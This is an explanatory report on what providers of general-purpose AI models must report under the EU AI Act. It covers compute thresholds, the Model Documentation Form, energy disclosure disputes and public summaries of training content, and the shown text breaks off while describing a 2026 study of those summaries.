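# Reporting duties for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act: common formats and ways to challenge developers' claims

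## Who must report what, and to whom

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts take effect in stages until August 2028. Most of the Act covers finished products, from border-control software to customer-service chatbots. Chapter V covers companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large models that many of those products run on. These companies must document their models, inform the businesses that build on them and publish a summary of the training content. Companies that supply the most capable models must also assess risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises them.

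### Models, systems and providers

According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is a system in this sense, and the model that produces its answers is subject to separate rules. A company that puts its own model into its own product must follow both sets of rules.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different products. The definition contains no number, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a rough test. A model should count if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and if it can generate text or speech, or turn text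 into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, typically takes about that much computation. Exceptions to the test can bring a model within the rules or keep it out. For example, a model that only transcribes speech stays outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP, because transcription is a narrow task. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the law. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

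The provider is the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A provider can be based anywhere, but one outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. Placing a model on the market can mean offering a download, a chatbot, or an API (a connection through which other companies' software uses the model). The European Commission interprets it to include internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. If a developer supplies a model only in the United States and a customer there sells a product containing it in France, the developer is still the provider unless it has clearly ruled out use on the EU market. If it has, the customer becomes the provider.

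A downstream provider is a business that builds an AI system on a model, such as a software firm that builds a legal research tool on another company's model. The firm may also modify the model by training it further on its own data. The Commission treats the firm as the provider of a new model only if this extra training used more than a third of the compute (total computation) used to train the original. The firm then documents only its changes and the new data. Often the firm won't know the original model's training compute, since the first provider may never have disclosed it. If the firm can't estimate it either, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. The Commission expects few modifications to cross these thresholds at present.

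### Models with systemic risk

Extra duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as risk specific to the most capable models, which could significantly affect the EU market through their reach or through harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society at large. Article 51 covers any model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. That is a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model, and the European Commission, citing a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group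 of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. In practice, providers learn this before they cross it, because they allot computing power months ahead. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how it made the estimate. An error of up to 30% is acceptable, so a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

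If a provider uses a model to generate private training data, it must count that computation toward the threshold, including the computation for samples it discarded. It does not have to count the computation used to test the model, or to train a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learned (a method called distillation). A distilled model can therefore stay under the threshold even if it is nearly as capable as its parent. The power to designate models can cover such cases, but only if someone notices them.

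A provider can dispute the classification by arguing, along with its notification, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The provider carries the burden of proof. Achieved or forecast benchmark results are relevant evidence, but safeguards are not, because the Commission considers that a risk exists if it needs safeguards. The extra duties continue while the Commission decides. Before the Commission rejects the argument, the provider sees a draft of the decision, can respond to it and can consult its file. The final decision must give reasons. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

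*Article 52* also requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No official list appears to be public as of early December 2026, sixteen months after Chapter V took effect. To tell whether a model carries the extra duties, outsiders have to rely on compute estimates or on what the developer chooses to disclose.

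### The reports and their readers

The table follows the amended Act as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Reader | What the provider supplies | Which providers | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities, on request | Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | All, except for qualifying open-source models | 53(1)(a), Annex XI |
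| Downstream providers | Documentation on capabilities, limitations and integration | All, except for qualifying open-source models | 53(1)(b), Annex XII |
| The public | Training content summary | All, open-source included | 53(1)(d) |
| The AI Office, without being asked | Notification that a model meets the systemic-risk condition; reports of serious incidents; for signatories of the Code's safety chapter, a Model Report | Providers of models with systemic risk | 52(1), 55(1)(c); Code of Practice |

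Every provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Article 53 does not require the provider to publish the policy.

Authorities see the technical documentation only if they request it. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request it on their behalf, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Model providers must make the documentation meant for downstream providers available without being asked. This duty also covers businesses that only intend to build on a model, so a firm choosing between two models should be able to read about both first, although trade secrets limit what the documentation includes.

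The last row of the table combines legal duties with voluntary commitments. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, and protect the models against cyberattacks, but it expressly requires them to report only serious incidents. The AI Office receives risk assessments without having to request them because signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to send them in a document called the Model Report. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects comparable openness from companies that have not signed, but the wording of the Act does not require it.

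Members of the public, including novelists, academics and consumers, have the least access. They have a legal right to see only one of these documents, the training content summary.

### The exemption for open-source models

Some developers release their models for anyone to download and change. Under Article 53(2) they need not write the technical documentation or the documentation for downstream providers, and those from outside the EU need no representative there. Three conditions apply, which the European Commission reads strictly:

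- The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence for research only fails, and so does one that demands a separate agreement above a certain number of users. A proportionate ban on dangerous uses is acceptable.
- The provider must not make money from access. Charging commercial users fails the test, as does offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertising. Optional paid support is fine.
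- The provider must publish the parameters along with information on the model's architecture and use.

The open-source exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training content summary, because a person who downloads a model can inspect its structure but learns little about its training data. The exemption does not apply at all to models with systemic risk, so developers of the largest open models must produce every report in the table.

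### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act states these duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, turns them into specific measures. Its Transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, a standard form for technical facts. The Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy, and the Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. But every provider must use the AI Office's template for the training content summary, whether or not it has signed the Code.

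Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act, notes that only a harmonised standard, a European technical standard with special legal status, creates a presumption of conformity. A signatory can therefore follow the Code and still breach the Act. Signing does simplify dealings with the regulator, which has said it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code and may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine.

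Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list did not include Meta, which had announced in 2025 that it would not sign, or the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

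A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. This also applies to a company that signs only some chapters, so xAI has to make its own case on transparency and copyright. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with the Code's and explains how they satisfy the Act, which in effect makes the Code the benchmark for non-signatories too. The Commission also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

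### When the duties apply

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the EU market from that date. For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce them and relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, examine models and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office still prefers to start with dialogues, but it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

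Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model throughout its life. On that reading, a new version released in 2026 can keep the 2027 deadline if the first model from the same run was on the market before 2 August 2025. Providers don't have to retrain these older models. If they can no longer retrieve information about the training data, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, they must disclose and justify the gap in the copyright policy and the training content summary.

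*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change model providers' reporting duties or these dates. The delays to 2027 and 2028 apply to high-risk AI systems. The regulation made the Commission responsible for judging whether a code of practice is adequate. It also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes.

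### Comparable, interoperable, contestable

Even when a report reaches the right reader on time, its usefulness depends on three properties.

Reports are comparable when their entries measure the same thing in the same way. The Act states this aim once, in Article 53(5), which lets the Commission prescribe methods of measurement to allow for "comparable and verifiable documentation", in particular for computing resources and energy use. Suppose one provider reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute and another reports 3.1 × 10^25. If both followed the Commission's counting rules, the figures are comparable, but only roughly. With a 30% margin of error, the true values could lie between 1.6 and 3.0 × 10^25 for the first and between 2.2 and 4.0 × 10^25 for the second, so the reader can't be sure which model used more compute.

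Reports are interoperable when different organisations and their software can exchange and reuse them without rewriting. For example, a firm that builds products on five models may want to track how much text each model accepts at once. If all five providers supply a data file with the same field name and unit, the firm's software can collect the values and detect changes. With PDF brochures, an employee has to read each one and copy out the number.

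A claim is contestable when someone can use an established procedure to dispute it, have it examined, receive an answer and have an error corrected. Suppose the documentation lists Finnish as a supported language and a customer finds that the model's Finnish is unusable. An email address for feedback would let the customer complain, but nobody would have to investigate or reply. The procedure for disputing a systemic-risk classification comes much closer to this standard because it includes a hearing, access to the file and a reasoned decision. However, that procedure is for the provider, and it covers challenges to the Commission's view of a model, not to the provider's own statements.

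Comparability, interoperability and contestability do not guarantee one another. If two providers run the same test under the same conditions but publish the scores in scanned documents, the results are comparable but not interoperable. If they put their scores in the same field of the same file format, but one model had one attempt at each question and the other had ten, software can line up the numbers but the comparison will be wrong. A long descriptive report in no standard format can still be contestable if a regulator has to investigate complaints about it.

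Whether a provider's claims can be challenged also depends on who may read the report. Article 78 makes the technical documentation confidential, so a researcher who suspects that a provider has understated a model's energy use cannot check the figure there, even if the Commission has defined it carefully.

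## The technical file and the Model Documentation Form

The Code of Practice's Model Documentation Form combines the technical file, which is the technical documentation for the authorities, with the documentation for downstream providers. It is the closest thing the EU has to a common format for facts about models. The Form works well for simple facts such as release dates, but less well for training compute and energy, because two providers can measure the same training run differently and both fill in the Form correctly.

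### What the annexes require

Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical file. The provider describes the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, licence and acceptable use policy. It also explains the main design choices and the reasons for them, and reports the training data and its sources, the compute, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk also describe their evaluations, their adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave) and how the software components fit together. The Code covers these additions in its Safety and Security chapter.

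Annex XII, the list for downstream providers, leaves out compute and energy but adds things a software firm needs, such as the hardware and software the model works with and the longest input it accepts. Under Article 53(1)(b), the documentation must also give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A model provider could complete every item of Annex XII and still break this rule if a customer couldn't tell from the documentation what the model does badly.

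### The Form and its readers

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) presents the Form as a way to compile all the required information in one place. Oliver and Bommasani were the chair and vice-chair of the group that drafted the Transparency chapter. Signatories must record all the information the Form lists, but they may use another layout. Boxes beside each field show who the information is intended for.

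| Group | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider, model name and versions, release dates, any model it derives from, proof of authenticity | Same | Same, without proof of authenticity |
| Architecture | Type, design, inputs and outputs, exact number of parameters | Type, design, inputs and outputs, range for parameters | Type, inputs and outputs with maximum sizes, range for parameters |
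| Distribution | Channels in use, licence, extra assets such as code | Channels in use, licence | Channels open to them, type of licence, extra assets |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable systems | Same | Same, plus integration, hardware and software |
| Training process | Methods, main choices and reasons | Same | Nothing |
| Data | Types, sources, selection, cleaning, checks, size to two significant figures | Same, but size to one significant figure | Types, sources and cleaning |
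| Compute | Training time in days, operations to two significant figures, method | Range for time, order of magnitude for operations, method | Nothing |
| Energy | Training energy, compute for running the model, methods | Same | Nothing |

The division leaves downstream providers with surprising gaps. A firm planning a Finnish-language product can learn from the Form that the provider trained the model on crawled web text, but not whether any of that text was in Finnish, because languages come under the scope of the training data, a field for authorities only. Annex XII includes the number of parameters, but the Form gives downstream providers only a range.

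The Model Documentation Form has no field for test scores or known weaknesses, even though Article 53(1)(a) requires the technical file to include evaluation results. A provider that relies on the Form has to document those results elsewhere.

### Versions and deadlines

Providers must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life. Signatories also keep each earlier version until ten years after the model went on the market. An update doesn't restart that period, because updates from the same pre-training run count as the same model. A provider that releases an update in year eight can therefore delete the superseded documentation two years later. Article 54 separately requires a foreign provider's EU representative to keep a copy of the technical file for ten years.

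Downstream providers can request more information than their part of the Form contains if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. A signatory must answer within 14 days "save for exceptional circumstances", which the chapter doesn't define, and the signatory can withhold trade secrets. The 14-day limit is in the Code, not the Act, so it doesn't bind a company that hasn't signed the Transparency chapter.

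When the AI Office requests information for the authorities, it sets a deadline in each request. Oliver and Bommasani explain that it must also state the legal basis and purpose, and can ask only for the items strictly necessary for its task at that time. The AI Office therefore has no standing collection of completed forms. To compare providers, it would have to request the same fields from several of them and justify each request.

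### Which entries are comparable

Dates, tick-boxes and the maximum input size are the easiest entries to compare. If one model accepts 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and another accepts a million, a downstream provider can see which accepts longer documents, although model providers divide text into tokens differently.

Ranges are less useful than exact parameter counts. Models with 51 billion and 99 billion parameters both fall into the band from 50 to 100 billion, and the top band starts at one trillion with no upper limit. Even an exact count can mislead, because in a mixture-of-experts model each token passes through only some of the parameters. Such a model with a trillion parameters in total may need less computation per token than one with 200 billion that uses all of them. The Form has a number field for total parameters but none for the parameters used per token.

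Dataset sizes raise a similar problem. The provider chooses the unit, which can be tokens, documents, images or hours of video, and it is unclear whether data used repeatedly in training counts once or each time. The European Commission's guidelines describe a model that was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so its dataset size could be reported as either 61 billion or about 10 trillion tokens.

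Much of the rest is free text. The recommended lengths in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* add up to about 3,000 words, including 400 on the training process and 200 on measures against bias. One provider might write that it filters out unsuitable web pages, while another might give the filter's error rate and the share of pages removed. Both answers describe a method, but only the second would let an authority judge how well the filter works.

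Two fields let providers choose between opposite kinds of answer. Under intended uses, a provider can list either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts. For the kinds of AI system that can contain the model, it can list either suitable or unsuitable systems. If one provider names customer support as an intended use and another lists only surveillance as a prohibited use, a customer can't tell whether the second provider considers its model suitable for customer support.

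### A worked example: training compute

Take a model with 70 billion parameters that a provider trains on 15 trillion tokens. For some large "dense" language models, in which every parameter helps to process every token, the European Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from the arithmetic. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The result is

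6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63% of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

Now suppose the provider trains the model on another 3 trillion tokens to make it better at programming. One trillion of these are synthetic, meaning another model wrote them. The provider used its own 400-billion-parameter model to generate 4 trillion tokens, kept the best quarter and did not publish any of them. Generating text doesn't adjust the model's parameters, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token.

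| Activity | Calculation | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training run | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Further training | 6 × 70 billion × 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating the synthetic text it kept | 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion | 0.8 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Generating the text it discarded | 2 × 400 billion × 3 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^25 |

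To decide whether the model is presumed to have systemic risk, the provider must use the final total in the table, which is over the threshold. If it left out the discarded text because the new model wasn't trained on it, the total would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to notify. If it had made the synthetic data public, it could have left out all the compute used to generate it, and the total would have stayed at 7.6 × 10^24. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. The compute used to train the 400-billion-parameter model doesn't count either. If that model was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the final total.

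For a model *without* systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. A second provider might do the same training as the first but use 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP on private synthetic data instead of 3.2 × 10^24. Its cumulative total would be 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, so its training compute by the Commission's definitions would be 7.6 × 10^24, compared with 1.1 × 10^25 for the first provider. The first provider's figure is more than 40% higher, although it used only about 9% more compute in all.

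The Form doesn't refer to either definition. It has a field for the "amount of computation used for training" and another in which the provider describes its method. An official could use that description to make the two providers' figures comparable, but only if both had said how much computation they used for synthetic data.

Providers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If the first training run took 4.4 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the estimate is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak speed and 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 50%. Both estimates could be acceptable, since the European Commission lets providers choose their method and allows an error of 30%.

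National authorities see even less. For the first training run they would receive only an order of magnitude, and the Form does not specify whether to round 6.3 × 10^24 down to 10^24 or to the nearest power of ten, 10^25. An authority trying to estimate the figure from the other fields would have a range of 50 to 100 billion parameters and a dataset size of 2 × 10^13 tokens, rounded to one significant figure. The formula then gives between 6 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25, so the authority could not tell which side of the threshold the run was on.

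### The same training run in megawatt-hours

Providers report training energy to two significant figures but decide for themselves what to include. Suppose each chip in the first training run draws 700 watts. Over 4.4 million chip-hours, the chips use about 3,100 megawatt-hours (MWh). If the rest of the server adds 400 watts per chip, the total is about 4,800 MWh. Cooling and other overheads might add 20%, bringing it to about 5,800 MWh. The provider could enter any of these figures if it described its method. If two providers with identical training runs chose the lowest and highest, a reader who compared only the figures would think that one model had used almost twice as much energy as the other.

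For inference, which means running the finished model, the Form records computation instead of energy because, according to a footnote, the energy depends on more than the model itself. The provider picks a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and reports the operations it took. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that would be roughly 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, and a provider that chose a million tokens would report ten times as much. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this difference, but the result doesn't show how many tokens each model needs to answer a typical question, which can affect the electricity bill more than the computation per token does.

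*AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a paper on climate rules for data centres and AI, proposed interpreting the Act to cover energy use from inference. It also compared points in a data centre where operators could measure energy, and recommended the servers. A common measuring point would settle the choice between 3,100, 4,800 and 5,800 MWh, though server measurements would leave out cooling.

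A provider can also enter "N/A" for training energy if it can't make an estimate because a compute or hardware supplier has not given it critical information. Annex XI has no such exception, and allows the provider to base the figure on the computational resources used if the energy consumption is unknown. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament, argued that the Form's exemption violates the Act and makes the duty unenforceable.

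Lagodinsky's objection seems strong in most cases. The Form already requires an estimate of training compute, and a provider that knows which chips it rented can turn that estimate into a rough energy figure. The exemption makes more sense if a cloud company refuses to disclose the hardware or its power use, but even then the AI Office would learn more from a wide range than from "N/A".

The European Commission replied that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, and Lagodinsky took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The inquiry began on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that the office asked the Commission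 to respond to the complaint about energy and to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code. The office closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to pursue the Act's aims on energy data, according to the headline of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to change the Code.

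### The unused power to fix the methods

The Commission could resolve most of these differences by using its power under Article 53(5) to set the methods in a delegated act, a binding measure that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The act could, for instance, require every provider to report cumulative compute and to measure energy at the same point in the data centre. A fixed method would also help inspectors verify the reported figures, because they could repeat the calculation from the provider's records.

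As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act under Article 53(5). That power is optional, whereas Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the systemic-risk thresholds when necessary. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, in which the Commission prioritised reviewing the compute threshold and listed energy reporting among the matters to set aside.

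In April, the Commission asked model developers to contribute to a study of AI energy use by 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The study covers training and inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* adds that the responses will inform a measurement framework for the Act and a possible energy and emissions label for AI.

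The Commission's guidelines only partly fill the gap for compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report hosted on the Commission's Joint Research Centre site, discusses the need for standard methods of estimating training compute, especially for complex architectures. It also examines how an authority might verify the training runs that a developer declares and detect undeclared ones, which a common formula for estimating compute would do little to reveal.

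### What developers publish

The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of their documentation but doesn't require it.

In November 2026, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for references to the Act (*Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). They collected all public models, datasets and demonstration apps created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. This gave them about 4.2 million "cards" (the pages where developers document their work), more than a million discussions and over 70 million descriptions of changes to files. They searched for four patterns, including "AI Act" and the regulation's number. Two people labelled each of the 3,332 matches by hand, agreed on 96% of them and settled the rest together. More than half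 the matches were irrelevant or not in English, and many contained "AIA", which is also the code for the Arosi language.

Only 1,394 cards mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,129 contained statements about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two. Some developers declared that they complied, and others told users in the EU that compliance was the users' responsibility. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues concluded that the statements dealt more with who was responsible than with how anyone had complied. In nine cards, the developer claimed that the Act or part of it did not apply. One of these developers mistook the Commission's rough test of 10^23 FLOP for a threshold in the Act.

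These counts don't measure compliance. A developer can complete the whole technical file without mentioning it on a public page, and many models on Hugging Face are too small to be covered or may qualify for the open-source exemption. The search also missed cards that contained the right information without naming the Act. The study does show that public model cards rarely explain how a model meets the Act.

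Outsiders alleged a violation in 15 of the 41 discussions that mentioned the Act. One user started ten of those 15, and other users reported that person as spam in three of them. Repository owners hid two of the ten. Four of the other five concerned licences or copyright, where outsiders can at least see whether a licence is missing. None of the discussions that the study describes disputes a compute or energy figure.

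### Trade secrets and the case for publishing more

Article 53(7) applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to anything an authority obtains under these duties, including trade secrets. The authority must keep the information private and protect it against cyberattacks. The implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 also has rules on protecting confidential information when the AI Office investigates a provider, both in model evaluations and in proceedings that can lead to a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

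Developers have good reasons to want the technical file kept confidential. A company may spend millions of euros finding out which data to remove and how long to train, and a competitor with the file could use the answers for free. Competitors can also work out undisclosed figures from ones that look harmless. Anyone who knows that a dense model has 70 billion parameters and took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train can divide the compute by six times the parameter count to get 15 trillion training tokens. A competitor who knew the hardware could also roughly estimate the compute from the energy used. Confidentiality may improve the file too, since providers that expected their answers to be published would have a reason to write as little as possible.

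But these reasons apply to some fields more than others. Release dates and acceptable use policies are usually public already. Any business that intends to build on a model is entitled to the downstream documentation, and some of these businesses compete with the provider, so that part of the Form is unlikely to contain the provider's most valuable secrets.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Researchers and downstream providers cannot see the energy figure, so an understatement could go unnoticed for years unless the AI Office requests the figure and checks it.

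A dispute under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, offers limited support for publishing more. In February 2026, the European Ombudsman disagreed with the Commission's view that it could presume an entire risk report by the social media platform X was confidential, and argued that the Commission should assess the report for disclosure. However, the Digital Services Act provides for such reports to be published eventually, and the AI Act has no such rule for the technical file.

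The Commission could publish more without giving competitors the exact figures, because the Form already contains a less precise version for national authorities. That version gives the number of parameters as a range, training time in bands of months and compute as an order of magnitude. Publishing these would reveal little about how to build a rival model, and researchers could check them against their own estimates. But national authorities receive the same energy figure as the AI Office, given to two significant figures, so the Commission would have to define ranges for energy first.

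## The public summary of training content

Anyone can read the training content summary, unlike the technical file. Article 53(1)(d) requires it to be "sufficiently detailed", and its aim, under recital 107, is to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. Most of the best-known developers had published at least one summary by early December 2026. However, a website owner who reads one usually can't tell whether the developer used the site.

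### What the template requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that every provider must fill in. The form covers data from every stage of training, copyrighted or not. It doesn't cover documents that a finished model retrieves to answer a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

The first part identifies the provider, the model and any model it derives from, and gives the date of the latest training data. For each type of content, the provider ticks one of three size ranges. For text, these are less than a billion tokens, between a billion and 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. One model in the middle range could have been trained on almost 10,000 times as much text as another. Maynard, who charts the published sizes on a personal website, places both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and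 Meta's Muse Spark in the top range.

The provider also describes the languages in the data, which downstream providers can't learn from the Model Documentation Form. These descriptions can be vague. For example, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports "substantial representation across EU official languages". A firm planning a Finnish-language product can infer that the data probably included some Finnish, but not how much.

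The second part covers where the data came from. Providers must name some sources and need only describe others.

| Source | What the provider must name | What it need only describe |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | Each "large" dataset, with a link | The rest |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | Nothing | The type of content, such as text or video |
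| Other private datasets | The main ones, if already publicly known | The rest |
| Websites the provider crawled | Its crawlers (programs that visit sites and copy pages) and the most-used domains | The kinds of site and content, the dates and how the crawlers behave |
| User data | Nothing | The services it came from and the type of content |
| Synthetic data | General-purpose models on the market that generated it | Other models that generated it |
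| Anything else, such as scanned books | Nothing | The source and the data |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. A provider that took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets therefore need not name a collection of 300 billion tokens, the equivalent of three million novels at 100,000 tokens each.

The list of domains (site addresses such as example.com) matters most to website owners. The provider ranks the domains it crawled by the amount of content it took from them and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule, and the wording allows two readings. The more natural one is 10% of the domains, so a provider that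 crawled a million would list 100,000. The other is the largest domains that together supplied 10% of the content, which could be a few dozen. Either way, the list excludes sites whose pages the provider got only through Common Crawl, because those come under public datasets.

The provider answers two yes-or-no questions about user data: whether it trained on people's interactions with the model, and whether it trained on data from its other services, which can include email and social media. The questions on synthetic data should reveal when a model was trained on another model's output. Without them, a provider could avoid disclosing a controversial dataset by training one model on it and then training a second model on text the first one generates.

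The template does not require a list of individual works, the names of companies that licensed content to the provider, or the proportions in which the provider mixed its sources. For domains below the cut-off, the European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular site, but providers can refuse.

A provider must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the EU market, on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model. If it trains the model on more data that makes the summary out of date, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't investigate whether the provider trained on a particular work. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever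 is higher.

### Copyright policies and complaints

Training a model on a work involves copying it, which usually requires permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content. Under this exception, a company can copy works it can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has opted out. A website owner can opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should avoid. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act therefore requires every provider's copyright policy to cover, in particular, finding and respecting these opt-outs.

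The third part of the template makes some of this policy public. The provider says which kinds of opt-out it honours and which ones the compilers of its datasets honoured. It also describes in general terms how it keeps the training data free of illegal content, including child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works.

Signatories of the Code's Copyright chapter make more specific promises. Their crawlers must obey robots.txt, not bypass paywalls, and skip sites that EU courts or public authorities recognise as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. Signatories also promise to reduce the risk that a model will reproduce protected works in its answers.

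Signatories must also name a contact point that rightsholders can reach electronically, and accept complaints from rightsholders or their representatives, such as societies that collect royalties for authors. A complaint must allege a breach of the chapter and be precise and well supported. Signatories must deal with complaints diligently, without arbitrariness and within a reasonable time. They can ignore a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or that repeats one they have already answered.

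This gives rightsholders more than a feedback address, but the procedure is weak. The chapter sets no deadline in days, whereas signatories of the Transparency chapter have 14 days to answer a downstream provider. The complainant has no right to see the company's records or to have someone outside the company review its answer. Asking whether a company trained on a particular book doesn't count as a complaint in this sense, because training on the book isn't necessarily a breach. Meta and xAI, which haven't signed the chapter, must have a copyright policy but don't have to provide this contact point.

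### The first five summaries

Five months after the duty took effect, few summaries existed. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that they searched for summaries in January 2026, starting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none from these six companies. They used search engines and AI search tools, then checked model pages, companies' legal pages and technical reports by hand. They found smaller developers through an index of open-source models. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the work.

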